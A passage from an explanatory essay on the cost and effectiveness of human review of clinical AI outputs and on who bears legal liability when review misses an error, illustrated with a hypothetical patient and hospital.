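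Thirty seconds is also an optimistic estimate for a treating physician to review a whole note. If treating physicians took a minute and caught 40% of the errors, they would still spend 2.1 hours per error caught, and each would spend 20 minutes a day on review. They would catch twice as many errors, so the extra time would probably be worthwhile.

### When both groups review

A hospital could have both the treating physicians and the specialists review every output. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both groups with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Together they would catch 120 of the 200 errors in 333 hours, or 2.8 hours per error caught. That is 20 more errors and 83 more hours than with the specialists alone.

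But the two groups may well miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of the errors are easy to see and 100 are hard. The treating physicians catch 40 easy errors and no hard ones, and the specialists catch 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones. Each group's overall catch rate is the same as before. On average, the physicians would catch 4 of the 10 easy errors the specialists miss. The two groups together would then catch 104 errors, and each of the 4 extra errors would take about 21 hours to catch.

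There is a little evidence that people overlook what AI overlooks. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 58% of those notes left out the same item. The researchers think the items were unimportant, which would make the overlap harmless. The drafts also included one invented procedure, which five of the six physicians removed and the least experienced left in.

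The groups could also miss different errors. Joan's physician can ask her about the diuretic, and a specialist may know that her readmission score works badly for patients with heart failure. If the two groups never caught the same error, together they would catch 140, and the physicians' 83 hours would add as many caught errors as if they had worked alone. A second review is therefore most useful when the second reviewer has different evidence.

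Double review is probably best used on the riskiest outputs. If treating physicians glance at everything and specialists also review the riskiest tenth, the review takes 108 hours. If physicians and specialists miss errors independently, it catches 88 errors, at 1.2 hours each. That is nearly as many as specialists would catch by reviewing everything, in less than half the time. The physicians would have to keep reading carefully even though they knew specialists were checking the riskiest outputs.

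### Queues, nights and interruptions

The hours in the table assume that a specialist always has an output to review and that no output has to wait. A hospital can't have both. At 90 seconds each, one specialist can review 40 outputs an hour. The simplest queueing model assumes that outputs arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal. If λ outputs arrive per hour and the specialist can review μ, the average wait in hours before a review starts is:

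λ / (μ(μ − λ))

| Outputs arriving per hour | Share of time the specialist is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |

An alert about a patient's breathing can't wait half an hour for review the way a discharge letter can, so the hospital has to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time, let urgent outputs jump the queue, or release them before review. If specialists are busy only 75% of the time, reviewing every output takes 3.3 paid hours per error, and reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes about 0.6. Outputs wait less time for a large team than for one equally busy reviewer, because each output can go to whoever is free first.

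A specialist reviewer on the night shift will inevitably have idle time. If ten outputs an hour need review, the work takes 15 minutes, but the specialist has to be there for the whole hour. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes three shifts a day, which requires about five full-time staff.

The treating physician has the advantage of usually being on duty already, but twenty reviews a day can mean twenty interruptions. If returning to the previous task takes another 15 seconds each time, the daily total rises to 125 hours, or 3.1 hours per error. Treating physicians would then be less efficient than specialists who are never idle. Reviewing several outputs together would save some of this time, but only for outputs that can wait.

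Specialist reviewers also interrupt ward staff. If specialists who review every output phone the ward about all 100 errors they catch and all 98 correct outputs they doubt each day, and each call takes two people three minutes, the calls add about 20 hours of staff time a day, about half of it spent on correct outputs.

### Training and system review

Teaching every physician takes a lot of time. The Swedish provider's programme for its note-taking software, described by Sanmark and colleagues, included four hours of sessions from the vendor and a one-hour course on using the software safely. A 20-hour course like the one in the *NEJM AI* trial would take 10,000 hours for 500 physicians, which is as much time as they might spend reviewing outputs over 120 days. The same course would take 100 hours for five specialists, although they would probably need much more than 20 hours each.

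The 10,000 hours of training could still be worthwhile. If the course raised the physicians' catch rate from 20% to 25%, they would catch ten more errors a day, or 3,650 a year. That is 2.7 hours of training per extra error in the first year, and the average would fall if the effect lasted longer. But nobody has shown that a course has this effect, and a hospital would struggle to test for it with a standard measure. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, says that no validated instrument yet measures the skills such a course would teach.

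The time and money needed for system review depend more on the number of AI systems than on the number of outputs. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Stanford needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. Specialists in the example would spend more than twice that time in one day if they reviewed every output. If such an audit led to changes that cut the example hospital's error rate from 2% to 1.9%, it would prevent ten errors a day.

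So system review seems to take little staff time, at least for a large hospital. At Stanford's rate, auditing 50 models would take about 2,900 hours, or less than a year's work for two people. The months of delay may matter more than the hours, because a vendor could update the model before the audit ends. The 115 hours also exclude the ongoing monitoring that the models need after the audit.

Few published figures show what that monitoring costs. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes how UW Health, a US health system, uses dashboards and weekly reviews and tracks whether staff use the licences it pays for. It also cites a six-month report from a New York health system that lists needs such as training, analytics and technical support, but the report's abstract gives no costs for them. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that health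 systems add the costs of validation, monitoring and oversight to the vendor's bill, and recalculate the total as usage changes. If hospitals published these totals, others could use them to replace the invented values in examples like this one.

### Small hospitals

A small hospital faces nearly the same audit costs as a large one, with far fewer patients to benefit, and it may not be able to do an audit at all. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025). He was probably too pessimistic about the best academic centres, but his claim is easy to believe of a hospital with one person in its data office.

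Specialist output review is even harder for a small hospital to justify. Suppose it has 300 outputs a day and wants a specialist to review the riskiest 30. The reviews would take 45 minutes a day, but the hospital would need five full-time staff to have a specialist available at any hour. Its treating physicians could check the same 30 outputs in a combined 15 minutes.

If twenty such hospitals shared one post, the specialist on duty would have 600 outputs to review every 24 hours, which would take 15 hours. Each hospital would pay for a quarter of a full-time salary. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses already work on about this scale, handling alerts for 21 hospitals in one programme, but those hospitals belong to the same organisation. Independent hospitals would also have to give outside reviewers access to their records, which may be in different systems, and agree on whom the reviewers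 should call.

Hospitals can share monitoring as well. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes regularly retesting AI devices on existing test data and creating registries that combine results from many health systems and flag worsening performance. Pooling results would help a small hospital detect rare errors that it might see only once a year. It would be less useful for a fault that affects only one hospital, because good results from the others could hide it.

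A small hospital can also use fewer AI systems. If it can't afford to audit an AI deterioration score or have someone answer the alerts at night, an early warning score that doesn't use AI may be the better choice. Drafting software is easier to justify because the physician who saw the patient can check the note, as long as the hospital allows time for this in the appointment.

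## Who answers for an error that review missed

Some errors will get past review under either arrangement, and someone may have to answer for them. That can mean paying compensation, which courts usually decide, or facing professional discipline, which state medical boards decide in the United States. It can also mean making sure the same error doesn't harm the next patient. These duties often fall on different people, and a physician who pays or faces discipline may have no power to fix the software.

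Suppose Joan Pratt has another chest X-ray the following spring, and the software reports it as normal. The X-ray shows a small tumour at the top of her left lung, but nobody notices it. Another physician finds the cancer 14 months later, after it has spread.

To win a malpractice case, Joan would have to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. NSO's slide deck *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* notes that few negligent injuries lead to claims and that there is little evidence so far of claims about software. With so few cases, much of the law is still a matter of prediction.

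Breach usually means negligence, which courts judge by what a reasonably careful physician would have done. If most careful physicians would also have missed the tumour, the one who missed it may not have been negligent. A low catch rate can therefore help an individual reviewer's defence, but it is a much weaker defence for a hospital that knew about it and relied on the review anyway.

### What the medical boards expect

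The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. Its April 2024 policy makes physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. A physician should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation and should document the reason for departing from one. Joan's physician couldn't satisfy a board by saying that the software had labeled the X-ray normal.

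The AMA objected to the policy. Its representative Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that it created a new duty and made the physician solely liable, whereas the AMA wanted shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy AI or put it in place badly.

Ehrenfeld's reading probably goes too far. The federation can't decide who pays damages, and a court can divide them among several defendants regardless of the policy. A patient's lawyer could still cite the policy as evidence of what a careful physician does. The policy's emphasis on physicians is understandable, because a medical board can suspend a physician's licence but has no such power over a software company.

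*AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) announces a report from the two organisations' joint forum, dated November 12, 2026, with priorities for modernising oversight and addressing liability. These priorities are not a new rule for boards, so they don't by themselves revise the 2024 policy.

### Blame for following AI and for rejecting it

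Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers write in *Calibrating AI Reliance* (2025), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, that a physician can face blame both for following wrong AI advice and for rejecting AI advice that turns out to be right. Avoiding both errors would require knowing in advance which outputs to trust, a standard they consider superhuman.

The AI's answer can affect a legal case even when the physician's work is the same, as Joan's X-ray shows. If the software had flagged the tumour and her physician had dismissed it as an old scar, the flag would be strong evidence against the physician. Because the software reported the image as normal, the physician can argue that the tumour was hard to see. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) adds that the standard of care may come to include AI, which would make it harder to defend ignoring a good tool.

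NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on November 9 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws shielding physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. Such laws would remove much of the legal pressure on the endocrinologist who believed the thyroid nodule was benign.

But physicians are sometimes wrong to reject AI advice, as the examiners in the Barrett's oesophagus study often were. If the law protected every rejection, a patient whose physician dismissed a correct cancer warning might have nobody to sue, since the physician would be immune and the software would have been right. A narrower law would be better, such as one that stops patients from using the disagreement itself as proof of negligence but leaves physicians liable for a careless examination.

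Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. How much this would help depends on the product's instructions. If they require physicians to check every image, a physician who read only the software's report did not use the product as intended. Vendors could weaken the shield by putting that requirement in every manual.

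### The AMA's framework of October 2026

The AMA published two documents on responsibility in October. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises the October 13 document, which concerns AI agents that perform clinical functions. This non-binding document advises health care providers to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

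An issue brief released on October 29 covers liability. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as a more detailed analysis that builds on the earlier guidance. The AMA's own press release calls for "clear accountability to protect patients and support trustworthy, responsible innovation".

Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the brief gives physicians, AI developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

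A separate proposal in an opinion piece, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, shows what a three-way division could look like in practice:

| Party | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Design, quality of the data, performance claims, and disclosure of known limits and updates |
| Health system | Choice of tool, local testing, security, training, and fit with the staff's work |
| Clinician | Appropriate use, checking in proportion to the risk, and a record of relying on or overriding the AI |

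Under this division, the developer would bear much of the responsibility for Joan's late diagnosis if it knew that the software often missed tumours at the tops of the lungs but didn't warn the hospital. If it had warned the hospital and the hospital hadn't told its physicians, the hospital would answer for that. If the hospital had told them to check the tops of the lungs themselves, and had given them time to do it, her physician would bear more of the responsibility.

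The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in moving liability to others. Its principle is still a good one, because holding people liable for errors they couldn't have prevented does little to prevent the next one. But in June the AMA's delegates asked for laws that would keep autonomous tools under the treating physician's direction, and if accountability follows authority, physicians who direct these tools are accountable for more.

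The policy the AMA adopted in November goes further in protecting physicians. Bettelheim reports that hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. Joan's hospital sends every X-ray through the software, so her physician had no real choice about using it. The AMA also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance, and to carry adequate liability insurance. Insurance matters to Joan because a small company without it might not be able to pay her if she won her case.

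### Contracts that move liability

An indemnification clause obliges one party to a contract to cover another's legal losses, so it can change who pays after a court has divided the blame. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses in vendors' contracts.

Suppose a jury awards Joan $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 10% to her physician. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays $900,000 and the developer pays nothing. Joan receives the same amount, provided the hospital can afford it. But the developer has less financial reason to fix the software, which other hospitals are still using.

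Cohen told Medical Brief that the parties may also blame one another, and that patients may struggle to learn how a product works or to propose a reasonable alternative design. These obstacles matter most when the patient's best claim is against the developer. Courts are much more familiar with claims that a physician didn't look at an X-ray properly.

A licence can also help the developer avoid liability altogether. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case suggests that a physician's review can protect a vendor in court even if it does little to protect patients. But this is only one case, and Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding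 that AI companies do bear responsibility for what their systems do.

An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) warns that these terms can make matters worse for clinicians, who have agreed in writing that the judgement was theirs alone. The writer used to give independent medical opinions under Texas law, and had a framework, the records, time to compare them and authority to decide. The writer argues that clinicians who sign a finished AI note get "a reviewer's liability without the conditions" for real review.

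### What the law says about the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or stop it.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use such systems. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and immediately report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

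Neither article requires the overseer to be the treating physician, or requires someone to check every medical output. A hospital could use a specialist team, or check only a sample of outputs from some tools, if the oversight suited the risk. It would find it harder to justify making 500 physicians the overseers without giving them training or any authority over the software.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

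The AI Act doesn't settle who compensates Joan. A European patient could seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which Cognizant explains makes companies that build AI into medical devices liable as manufacturers. The patient has to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Countries have done less to settle the liability of the other parties. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey which found that fewer than one in ten countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for AI errors.

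California gives review a more limited legal effect. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must tell them that AI produced the message and how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

If AI drafts a message telling Joan that her X-ray is normal, and a nurse at the clinic reads it before it goes out, the clinic doesn't have to tell her that AI was involved. This exemption applies when any licensed provider reviews the message, whether a specialist reviewer or her own physician. It doesn't require the reviewer to look at the X-ray, where an error would show, and it doesn't determine who is liable if the message is wrong. A hurried reading could therefore mean that Joan isn't told about the AI, even though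 the message is no safer.

### If her own physician reviewed the X-ray

Suppose Joan's regular physician looked at the image, agreed with the software and signed the report. A court would probably compare this physician with careful family physicians, not with radiologists. If careful family physicians would usually have missed the tumour, Joan may have a better case against the clinic for relying on a family physician to check the software's X-ray reports. If they would have seen it, her physician may be liable, and so may the clinic as the physician's employer.

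The software's records could help either side. Becker's Hospital Review recommends time-stamped audit trails that show which version of a model ran, what it reported and how uncertain it was. If the records showed that the physician had the image open for eight seconds, that could suggest carelessness, but if they also showed 40 other reports waiting that afternoon, that would be evidence about how the clinic scheduled the work.

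The board would ask whether the physician had acted properly, and it could discipline them even if Joan didn't sue. It might order the physician to get more training in reading X-rays, which would help their other patients, but it couldn't order the developer to retrain the model.

### If a specialist approved it

The law on radiologists suggests that a reviewer who never meets the patient could still face a lawsuit. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), a radiologist read a woman's chest X-ray as part of a screening for her employer. The X-ray showed an abnormality, but nobody told her, and about ten months later she learned that she had lung cancer. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the radiologist could owe her a duty of care even without a doctor–patient relationship.

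US courts have usually found that a physician who informally advises a colleague about a case, as in a corridor conversation, owes the patient no duty, but it is not always clear which advice counts as informal. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner phoned a hospital physician about admitting a patient, and he decided against admission. The patient died within days. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the physician could have foreseen that the nurse practitioner would rely on his decision and that the patient might be harmed.

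A specialist whose job is to approve Joan's X-ray report looks much more like the radiologist than like the colleague in the corridor, because the hospital assigned the review, the specialist saw the image, and everyone expected her physician to rely on the result. An algorithmic consultant who answers a question about Joan's scan is probably close to *Warren v. Dinter*, especially if the answer goes in her record. A consultant who approved the software months earlier, for patients in general, is further from either case. In that situation, Joan's stronger claim would probably be that the hospital tested or chose the software badly.

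Joan's treating physician would have a better defence than under the previous arrangement, because relying on a specialist's reading is often reasonable. Accepting a normal report without question would be much less reasonable if she had been coughing up blood. Physicians may welcome specialist review partly for this protection, but it also gives them a reason to look less carefully.

Each specialist could be held responsible for far more missed errors than each treating physician, even though hospitals would hire specialists because they catch more. In the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 outputs a day, treating physicians who review everything miss 160 errors a day, or about one every three days for each physician. Specialists who review everything miss 100 a day, but each specialist misses about 3 per eight-hour shift, or 700 a year. If they review only the riskiest tenth of outputs,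 each misses about 19 a shift, or over 4,000 a year.

Very few missed errors would lead to a claim, but those in the riskiest tenth of outputs are likely to include the worst. The hospital would need to insure the reviewers and tell them what their approval covers. A medical board would also need to avoid treating many missed errors as proof of incompetence when a reviewer has handled thousands of difficult outputs.

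### If nobody was meant to look

Now suppose the hospital lets the software clear X-rays it classifies as normal by itself and audits a small sample. Joan's X-ray was not in the sample. No reviewer made a mistake about it, so her claim would have to be against the hospital for choosing this arrangement, or against the developer.

One traditional test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that skipping a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is less than the harm it would probably prevent. The rule for deciding when review is worthwhile has the same form, so by Hand's reasoning a hospital could be careless to skip review if its reviewers catch most errors, but reasonable to skip it if they catch few.

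Courts seldom do this arithmetic openly, but a hospital that had measured its catch rates could at least use them to explain its decision instead of having to defend a guess.

The developer may be easier to sue than in the other arrangements, because it can hardly argue that a doctor made the final decision when it sold the software to produce final reports. But Joan would still have to show that the product was defective or that someone had been negligent. Even excellent software misses some tumours, so she could be seriously injured and receive no compensation. A hospital that saves money by dropping review could agree with the developer to compensate patients like her without proof of fault.

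Payment rules may make the hospital's responsibility clearer. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal that would let hospitals bill for AI outputs that involve no physician at the point of care. A hospital that charged for reading Joan's X-ray could hardly argue that it was not responsible for the reading.

Professional discipline works poorly under this arrangement because the software has no licence to lose. Some people have considered licensing AI. A proposal in the AMA's March papers, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), would have the association draft model legislation to stop the medical boards' federation from enabling such licensing. Licensing has one advantage, which is that suspending a system's licence could protect every patient in a state at once, but a regulator could have the same power over a product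 without treating it as a doctor.

### Who can stop it from happening again

To prevent the same error from happening again, someone has to see the pattern, and someone has to be able to change the software or how the hospital uses it. Joan's physician knows about one missed tumour at most. The developer can retrain the model but may never learn what happened to Joan. The hospital can compare the software's reports with later diagnoses and withdraw the software, if that is someone's job.

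Everyone can easily assume that monitoring clinical AI is somebody else's job. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals can't see how the systems work and so have trouble finding flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

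Cognizant points out that Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one outside study, and that as decision support software without FDA clearance, it was subject only to the hospitals' own governance. A hospital that left the monitoring to Epic would have had no regulator to notice the problem.

The law can also assign a task to someone who can't do it. According to the AMA, a federal discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. But if the X-ray software missed more tumours in women than in men, only system review could reveal the difference.

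The AMA advises health systems to make an executive accountable for AI. This is more useful than making everyone responsible, but the executive needs the authority to suspend a tool and a way to hear about its failures. The physician who found Joan's cancer has the best evidence that the first X-ray report was wrong, but works at a different hospital. Unless that physician knows whom to call, the software may keep clearing X-rays like hers.
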